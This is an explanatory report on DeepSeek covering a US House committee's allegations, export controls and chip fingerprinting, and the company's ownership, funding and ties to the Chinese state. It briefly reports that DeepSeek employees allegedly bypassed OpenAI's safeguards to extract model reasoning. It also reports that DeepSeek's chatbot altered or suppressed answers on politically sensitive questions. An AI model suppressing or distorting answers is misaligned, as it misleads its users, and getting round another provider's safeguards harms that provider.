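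The committee had stronger evidence for its claims about High-Flyer. It described the fund and DeepSeek as an "integrated ecosystem" under Liang's control, and said that High-Flyer provided $420 million of initial funding and that the two companies shared Fire-Flyer II. Its evidence included Chinese corporate filings, the paper by An and colleagues and a newspaper report that High-Flyer had put in 3 billion yuan. Patel and colleagues also reported that the two companies shared staff and GPUs.

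Some of the committee's sourcing is careless, though. Its translation of the newspaper headline calls High-Flyer "Ubiquant", the name of its Beijing rival. Another source is an investor-forum post whose title connects High-Flyer's Firefly cluster with Firefly Factory, a brand of a state-owned electronics distributor, but the similar names are weak evidence of a connection.

The claims about the Chinese government mostly concern association. DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou. Liang studied under a professor whose research had military uses, a point the committee took from the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns*. The committee also alleged ties to Zhejiang Lab, a state research institute, and to state-linked hardware distributors. None of this shows that the government directed DeepSeek's research or supplied its chips.

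The committee cited DeepSeek's privacy policy, under which the company collects chat histories, device details and typing patterns and stores them in China. Chinese law can compel companies to share such data with the state. The security company Feroot found code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. In its summary, the committee presents this link as a channel for Americans' data, but it acknowledges in the body of the report that the extent of any transmission "remains unconfirmed". Other researchers found that the app sent some data without encryption.

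The committee also wrote that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The press release described this as more than 85% of all the chatbot's responses. The figure comes from a test by the software company Promptfoo, in which DeepSeek censored its answers to 1,156 of 1,360 questions. Promptfoo had chosen the questions for their sensitivity, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use.

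The last major charge was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models this way, but kept the supporting document private. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* noted that OpenAI faced lawsuits for allegedly training on other people's work. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although V3's training data came from the web and could have included some of their output.

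DeepSeek's access to H100s remains in dispute. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of them and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade US export controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Neither side published its evidence.

### Blackwell chips and the US response

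In January 2026 Moolenaar accused Nvidia of helping DeepSeek get more out of its H800s. His letter for the House Select Committee on China (2026) cited Nvidia documents showing that its engineers had given DeepSeek technical support. He quoted, as internal reporting, a statement that V3 needed only 2.788 million GPU-hours, but the same sentence appears in the public summary of DeepSeek's V3 paper. Moolenaar acknowledged that when Nvidia helped DeepSeek, the company was not on any US blacklist and no public information identified it as a military contractor. He argued that the Chinese military's later use of DeepSeek's models showed that a seller can know little about where its technology will end up.

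In December 2025 the technology outlet The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, which had been taken out of data centres in other countries and shipped to China in parts. Nvidia called this far-fetched but said it would follow up any tip. In June 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US officials worried Chinese companies had bought the chips through subsidiaries abroad, and that the government had issued guidance to stop this.

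The first public technical evidence came in November from Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers. A GPU generates these in many parallel threads, and the number of threads depends on the chip, so different chips can produce different numbers from the same seed. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. Unemployment Labs searched for the combination of seed and thread count that best matched the traces in each published model. DeepSeek's V4 models matched Blackwell, while its earlier ones matched Hopper. The researchers also reproduced the match for the smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, on a real Blackwell chip.

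This is better evidence than an anonymous official's word, because anyone can download the models and repeat the test. But it identifies only the chip that created the starting numbers, which takes a tiny part of the work. The same cluster probably then did the training, but the traces cannot confirm it. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) points out that the traces also do not show where the chips were or who owned them. DeepSeek could have rented them in a data centre abroad, the kind of arrangement the November rule was written to restrict.

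The US government has so far acted against suppliers but not DeepSeek. Its main tool is the Entity List, which names companies that American suppliers need a hard-to-get licence to sell to. A government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the Trump administration held off to avoid a clash with Beijing, according to a Reuters report covered in Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by urging the US to stop "politicizing" trade and technology, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

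On 25 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek was not among them. The department cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies would divert advanced chips but did not assert that they had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

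### Did the export controls fail?

After R1 came out, many commentators in both countries argued that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models. They also said DeepSeek had shown that good AI did not need huge numbers of advanced chips. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS saw some merit in the first argument but rejected the second.

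The opposing view is that controls take years to work. Patel and colleagues attributed the size of DeepSeek's cluster to this lag. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that DeepSeek's chips included some shipped before they were banned, some the US had not yet banned but should have, and some that were probably smuggled. He expected the controls to matter more later, when leading models would need millions of chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support his account of V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly drawn, but little evidence about the stricter 2023 rule.

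DeepSeek now seems to be short of chips even though it has money, as we would expect if the controls work with a delay. It raised about 150 billion yuan in 2026 and plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei could offer it only about 16,000, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). Liang reckons that one Nvidia card does the work of four Huawei cards, so 16,000 would be equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia cards. Even the full 160,000 would be equivalent to 40,000, fewer than the number of Hopper GPUs that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek could already use in early 2025.

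DeepSeek could afford 160,000 Huawei chips. By September Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan per chip, up 20% to 50% in two months. At 250,000 yuan each, the chips would cost 40 billion yuan, about a quarter of what DeepSeek had raised. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory pushed up the price. The US has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024, so export controls probably contributed to Huawei's memory shortage as well as DeepSeek's chip shortage.

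Still, a shortage of chips has not put DeepSeek far behind. In its technical report on V4, released in April 2026, the company estimated that it trailed the best closed models by three to six months. If the Blackwell evidence is right, part of the reason is that export controls failed to keep restricted chips from DeepSeek. That evidence would also cast doubt on press reports that DeepSeek was moving V4's training from Nvidia to Huawei chips. As late as September, people in the industry were saying that Huawei's chips would only run finished models and that DeepSeek still depended on whatever Nvidia chips it could find for training.

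The controls have also given Huawei an unusually useful customer. Huawei engineers now work in DeepSeek's offices and use what DeepSeek learns from training to design their next chips. DeepSeek has published six software components for Huawei's Ascend chips, which other Chinese developers can use. It may start pre-training, the longest stage of building a model, on the 950DT at the end of 2026. Huawei plans to reserve for DeepSeek most of the first batch of the 950DT's successor, the 960DT, due in early 2027. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek is still looking for more Nvidia cards.

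## Who founded, staffed, paid for and controls DeepSeek

In April 2023 High-Flyer announced an independent research body that would "explore the essence of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. Rumours spread that High-Flyer would use AGI to trade and that its fund managers would soon lose their jobs. Lu Zhengzhe replied on social media that "AGI will not be used for trading stocks" (Xu, 2023, *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*).

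High-Flyer named the new organization DeepSeek in May 2023. DeepSeek's Beijing company dates from 16 May, and the Hangzhou company that now owns it dates from 17 July.

### Research first, products later

That May, Liang told the journalist Yu (于) that DeepSeek would do research and leave applications to others. He thought language models were probably a necessary step towards AGI, because human thinking might be a process of language. He said DeepSeek would publish most of its results so that even a small developer could use large models cheaply. He admitted that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for any of this, since basic research earns so little.

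He gave a second interview to Yu in July 2024, two months after DeepSeek had started a price war in China with its V2 model. V2 cost users 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said DeepSeek still made a small profit at that price and that he hadn't expected rivals to cut their prices too. He also promised that DeepSeek would keep releasing its models openly, which OpenAI and the French company Mistral had stopped doing. His reasons were partly practical. He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, that publishing attracted researchers, and that secrecy would only delay competitors for a while.

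In his 2023 interview, Liang called High-Flyer "one of our funders" and said he was talking to others. Many venture capitalists were wary of funding research because they needed products soon and a way to sell their shares later, so DeepSeek's lack of outside money was at first partly the investors' choice. By his July 2024 interview, Liang had no plans to raise money in the short term, and said that bans on advanced chips were the problem, not money. After R1 made DeepSeek famous in early 2025, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that tried to invest, and Liang put them off, according to Nover in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*.

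### What the fund gave the lab

High-Flyer let DeepSeek use the Fire-Flyer II cluster and lent it engineers in the early months, when the new company was short of staff. The money came entirely from High-Flyer's balance sheet, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). The legal form of this funding is unclear. DeepSeek's registered capital was 10 million yuan in January 2025, far below the $420 million that the US House committee said High-Flyer had provided. High-Flyer could have lent the rest, donated it or paid DeepSeek for research.

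The two businesses also shared an office building and a phone number, according to Exovera's January 2025 profile of DeepSeek, which draws on Chinese company records. DeepSeek's statutory supervisor, Wang Miaojun, was also High-Flyer's head of compliance. How many people worked for DeepSeek alone is unclear. Exovera counted 139 research and development staff, but the Hangzhou company had 46 people on its social insurance in 2025, up from 4 in 2023, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026). The Beijing company probably employed many of the others, and some may have stayed on High-Flyer's payroll.

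DeepSeek also adopted High-Flyer's practice of hiring for ability over experience. One of the fund's two main salespeople had exported machinery, and the other had written software for a broker. Most of DeepSeek's core technical staff had graduated within the past two years. Liang argued that experienced people repeat the method they already know, while beginners have to work out what suits the problem. DeepSeek reportedly turned away some candidates just for having more than eight years' experience.

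Liang's best example was multi-head latent attention, the technique behind much of V2's low price. When a language model writes, it keeps a record of the text so far in memory, and this technique shrinks that record to between 5% and 13% of the usual size. The technique began as one young researcher's own idea, and DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. Everyone on the V2 team came from within China.

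### Did High-Flyer ever own DeepSeek?

According to company records from January 2025, none of High-Flyer's fund-management companies was a shareholder in DeepSeek. This contradicts press reports, which often describe DeepSeek as owned by High-Flyer or as its subsidiary. Liang held 1% of DeepSeek directly, and Ningbo Cheng'en, a holding partnership, held the other 99%. A holding partnership pools several people's stakes in a company, and its managing partner casts the votes. Liang owned 50.1% of Ningbo Cheng'en. Nearly all the rest belonged to a second partnership, in which he and senior High-Flyer colleagues had stakes.

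Exovera's profile includes a table that seems to contradict this. It lists DeepSeek among the companies in which High-Flyer's management group holds shares, with a stake of 84.29%. But that number is Liang's personal stake, counting what he held through the partnerships. He owned 68.21% of the second partnership and of the small company that manages Ningbo Cheng'en, so the sum is:

- Liang's share of Ningbo Cheng'en: 50.1% + 68.21% × (49.8% + 0.1%) = 84.14%
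- His share of DeepSeek: 1% + 99% × 84.14% = 84.29%

The data company WireScreen also gives a figure of 84% for Liang.

DeepSeek's first shareholder is missing from the records. Ningbo Cheng'en did not exist until 31 July 2023, two weeks after DeepSeek was registered, and became its shareholder in August, so somebody else must have held the shares until then. Exovera cites a report that one of High-Flyer's management companies established DeepSeek, so that company may have been the first owner for a few weeks.

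High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, while Liang and his colleagues owned it. High-Flyer's clients have no claim on DeepSeek's shares, though their fees helped build it. Three High-Flyer veterans, Li Huan, Zheng Dawei and Chen Zhe, held about 9.5% of DeepSeek between them before the second funding round, according to 投资界. WireScreen also names Xu Jin, the co-founder whom High-Flyer suspended in 2023, among the partners who control DeepSeek. But the three veterans' stakes account for nearly all of the second partnership that Liang doesn't own, which leaves little or nothing for Xu.

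### Why Liang changed his mind

DeepSeek's April 2026 report on V4 listed nearly 300 authors and marked ten of them as having left. Those who left included Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first language model, who went to Tencent, and Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, who reportedly joined ByteDance. DeepSeek had trained the beginners it hired so well that larger companies now wanted them.

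DeepSeek's staff had options to buy its shares, but the company had no outside investors to set a market price, so the options were hard to compare with a rival's salary offer. According to Huxiu, Liang told investors that keeping the team stable was the one interest DeepSeek could not compromise on. The first funding round valued the company at about 350 billion yuan before the new money, and DeepSeek set aside a further 5% of its shares for employees, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at that valuation.

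Still, a small sale of shares would have been enough to put a price on the options. Computing costs better explain the size of the rounds, because DeepSeek was starting to build its own data centres and could hardly have paid for them out of High-Flyer's fees. Its operating losses were small by comparison. From January to July 2026 it had a net loss of 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million. At that rate, the roughly 150 billion yuan it raised would cover its losses for more than a century.

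Liang set out his plans to potential investors at an online meeting in May. A transcript of nearly four hours leaked in July, and Feng (2026) reported that "restraint", including low prices and open models, was a repeated theme. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but weeks before the leak a source had told Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that Liang had said DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Despite its low prices, DeepSeek had a gross margin of 82.9% on selling access to its models. That margin excludes research costs, so the company could still lose money.

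### Two rounds in five months

The first round closed in mid-June and raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in 20 billion himself. Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and Monolith each contributed about 3 billion, two smaller investment firms 1.5 billion each, and China's national AI fund just under 1 billion.

Negotiations for a second round began in July. DeepSeek paused them at the end of the month, reportedly because of the leaks, and restarted them quietly in August. The target rose from at least 10 billion yuan to about 100 billion, and DeepSeek finally raised about 105.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, or $92 billion. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that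 Tencent and CATL again invested the most, at 10 billion yuan each. The other investors included phone and car makers, chip companies, China Mobile and China Telecom.

Even large investors had little say in the terms. 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reports that some asked for better terms and were told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek gave them little information about itself and vetted the people who funded them. Tencent, which had hired one of DeepSeek's best-known researchers, became its largest outside investor without getting a vote.

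In each round, nearly all the outside investors put their money into a new holding partnership instead of buying DeepSeek's shares directly. The two partnerships have the same managing partner, the company Hangzhou Chengce, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, which contributed 0.0001% of the second partnership's capital but controls all of that partnership's votes in DeepSeek.

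China Mobile, for example, holds 7.6522% of the second partnership, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, so its economic stake in the company is 1.32%. That stake carries no votes and, judging by what Tencent paid for its share, cost China Mobile about 8 billion yuan.

The table shows how DeepSeek's ownership has changed. The November figures are each holder's registered capital divided by the new total, assuming the existing partnerships bought no more shares.

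| Shareholder | January 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, directly | 1% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Ningbo Cheng'en (Liang and colleagues) | 99% | 60.2% | 49.7% |
| First-round partnership | – | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Second-round partnership | – | – | 17.3% |
| National AI fund | – | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Liang controls every line except the last. DeepSeek confirmed this in August, when it bought shares in the robot maker Unitree's stock-market listing and had to disclose its owners. 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026) reports that DeepSeek said Liang controlled 99.7207% of the company. After the second round, the figure is about 99.6%.

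His economic stake is smaller because part of Ningbo Cheng'en belongs to his colleagues. Huxiu put it at over 75% after the first round, and the method above gives 82%. After the second round it was 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The same dilution would have reduced the three veterans' 9.5% to about 7.8%.

What Liang received for his 20 billion yuan is less clear. Outside investors paid about 31 billion for 8.8% of DeepSeek, so on the same terms he should have gained more than 5%. But his direct stake fell from 34% to 31% when the first round appeared in the records. He may have received his shares earlier, since his direct stake had risen from 1% to 34% at some point after January 2025. If the 20 billion paid for that increase, he paid a far lower price than the outsiders.

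### The planned listing

DeepSeek is preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. It has hired CITIC Securities, one of its investors, to manage the listing. In September it appointed a chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, formerly a partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. DeepSeek could apply by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. During the first funding round, Liang told investors that he hadn't founded the company in order to list it.

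A listing would not let investors sell quickly. Those who joined the first partnership agreed to keep their shares for five years, until 2031. Second-round investors are limited by a Chinese rule that anyone who buys shares in the 12 months before a listing application must hold them for 36 months. If DeepSeek applies this year, second-round investors can sell from late 2029.

### How close is DeepSeek to the Chinese state?

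Liang's voting power does not settle whether DeepSeek is independent of the government, which has other ways to influence a private company.

The state's formal stake is small. The national AI fund was the only outside investor in the first round to become a direct shareholder with voting rights. 科创板日报 reported in July that it held about 0.28%. The fund may have invested again in the autumn, because the second partnership bought slightly fewer shares than DeepSeek issued, and the difference was worth about 1 billion yuan, close to what the fund had paid in June. If it did, it would still hold only about 0.4% of the votes.

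Other state-backed investors invested through the second partnership. China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities and two funds linked to the investment bank CICC together hold about 20% of it, equivalent to 3.5% of DeepSeek, but have no votes. One state-backed investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure.

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang spoke at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business leaders for comments on the government's annual work report. In February he attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with the heads of private companies. The invitations show that China's leaders valued DeepSeek, but many other executives also attended these events, so the invitations don't show that the leaders gave Liang instructions.

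Travel restrictions on DeepSeek's staff suggest that the Chinese government has some influence over the company. In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees could not travel abroad freely and had handed in their passports. DeepSeek may have wanted to protect its secrets, but companies rarely hold employees' passports for that reason, and Chinese officials were reportedly discouraging other AI experts from visiting the United States at the time.

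The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires DeepSeek, like every other Chinese company, to cooperate with state intelligence work. Liang could not lawfully refuse a request for help, however many votes he held. This is the best argument that DeepSeek lacks the kind of independence that matters to foreign governments, although it applies equally to Chinese companies with no state investors.

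Those who see growing state influence can also point out that DeepSeek now needs the securities regulator's approval to list its shares and depends on Huawei for chips that are in short supply. The government could use either dependence to put pressure on the company without owning any shares. The second round also brought in far more state-backed money than the first, from investors who may be useful to DeepSeek as customers or suppliers.

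However, the state has had several chances to take a larger formal role and has not taken them. Before the first funding round, some speculated that China's main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, would lead it. Liang led it himself, and the national AI fund supplied only about 2% of the money. State-owned companies then accepted the same terms as private ones, with no voting rights. Liang also chose to go without outside money for three years and to give away models that the government might have preferred to keep in China.

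The evidence therefore indicates that Liang controls ordinary decisions, such as what DeepSeek researches, whom it hires and whether it publishes its models. It is much less clear what would happen if the government strongly objected to one of these decisions, because no such dispute has become public.
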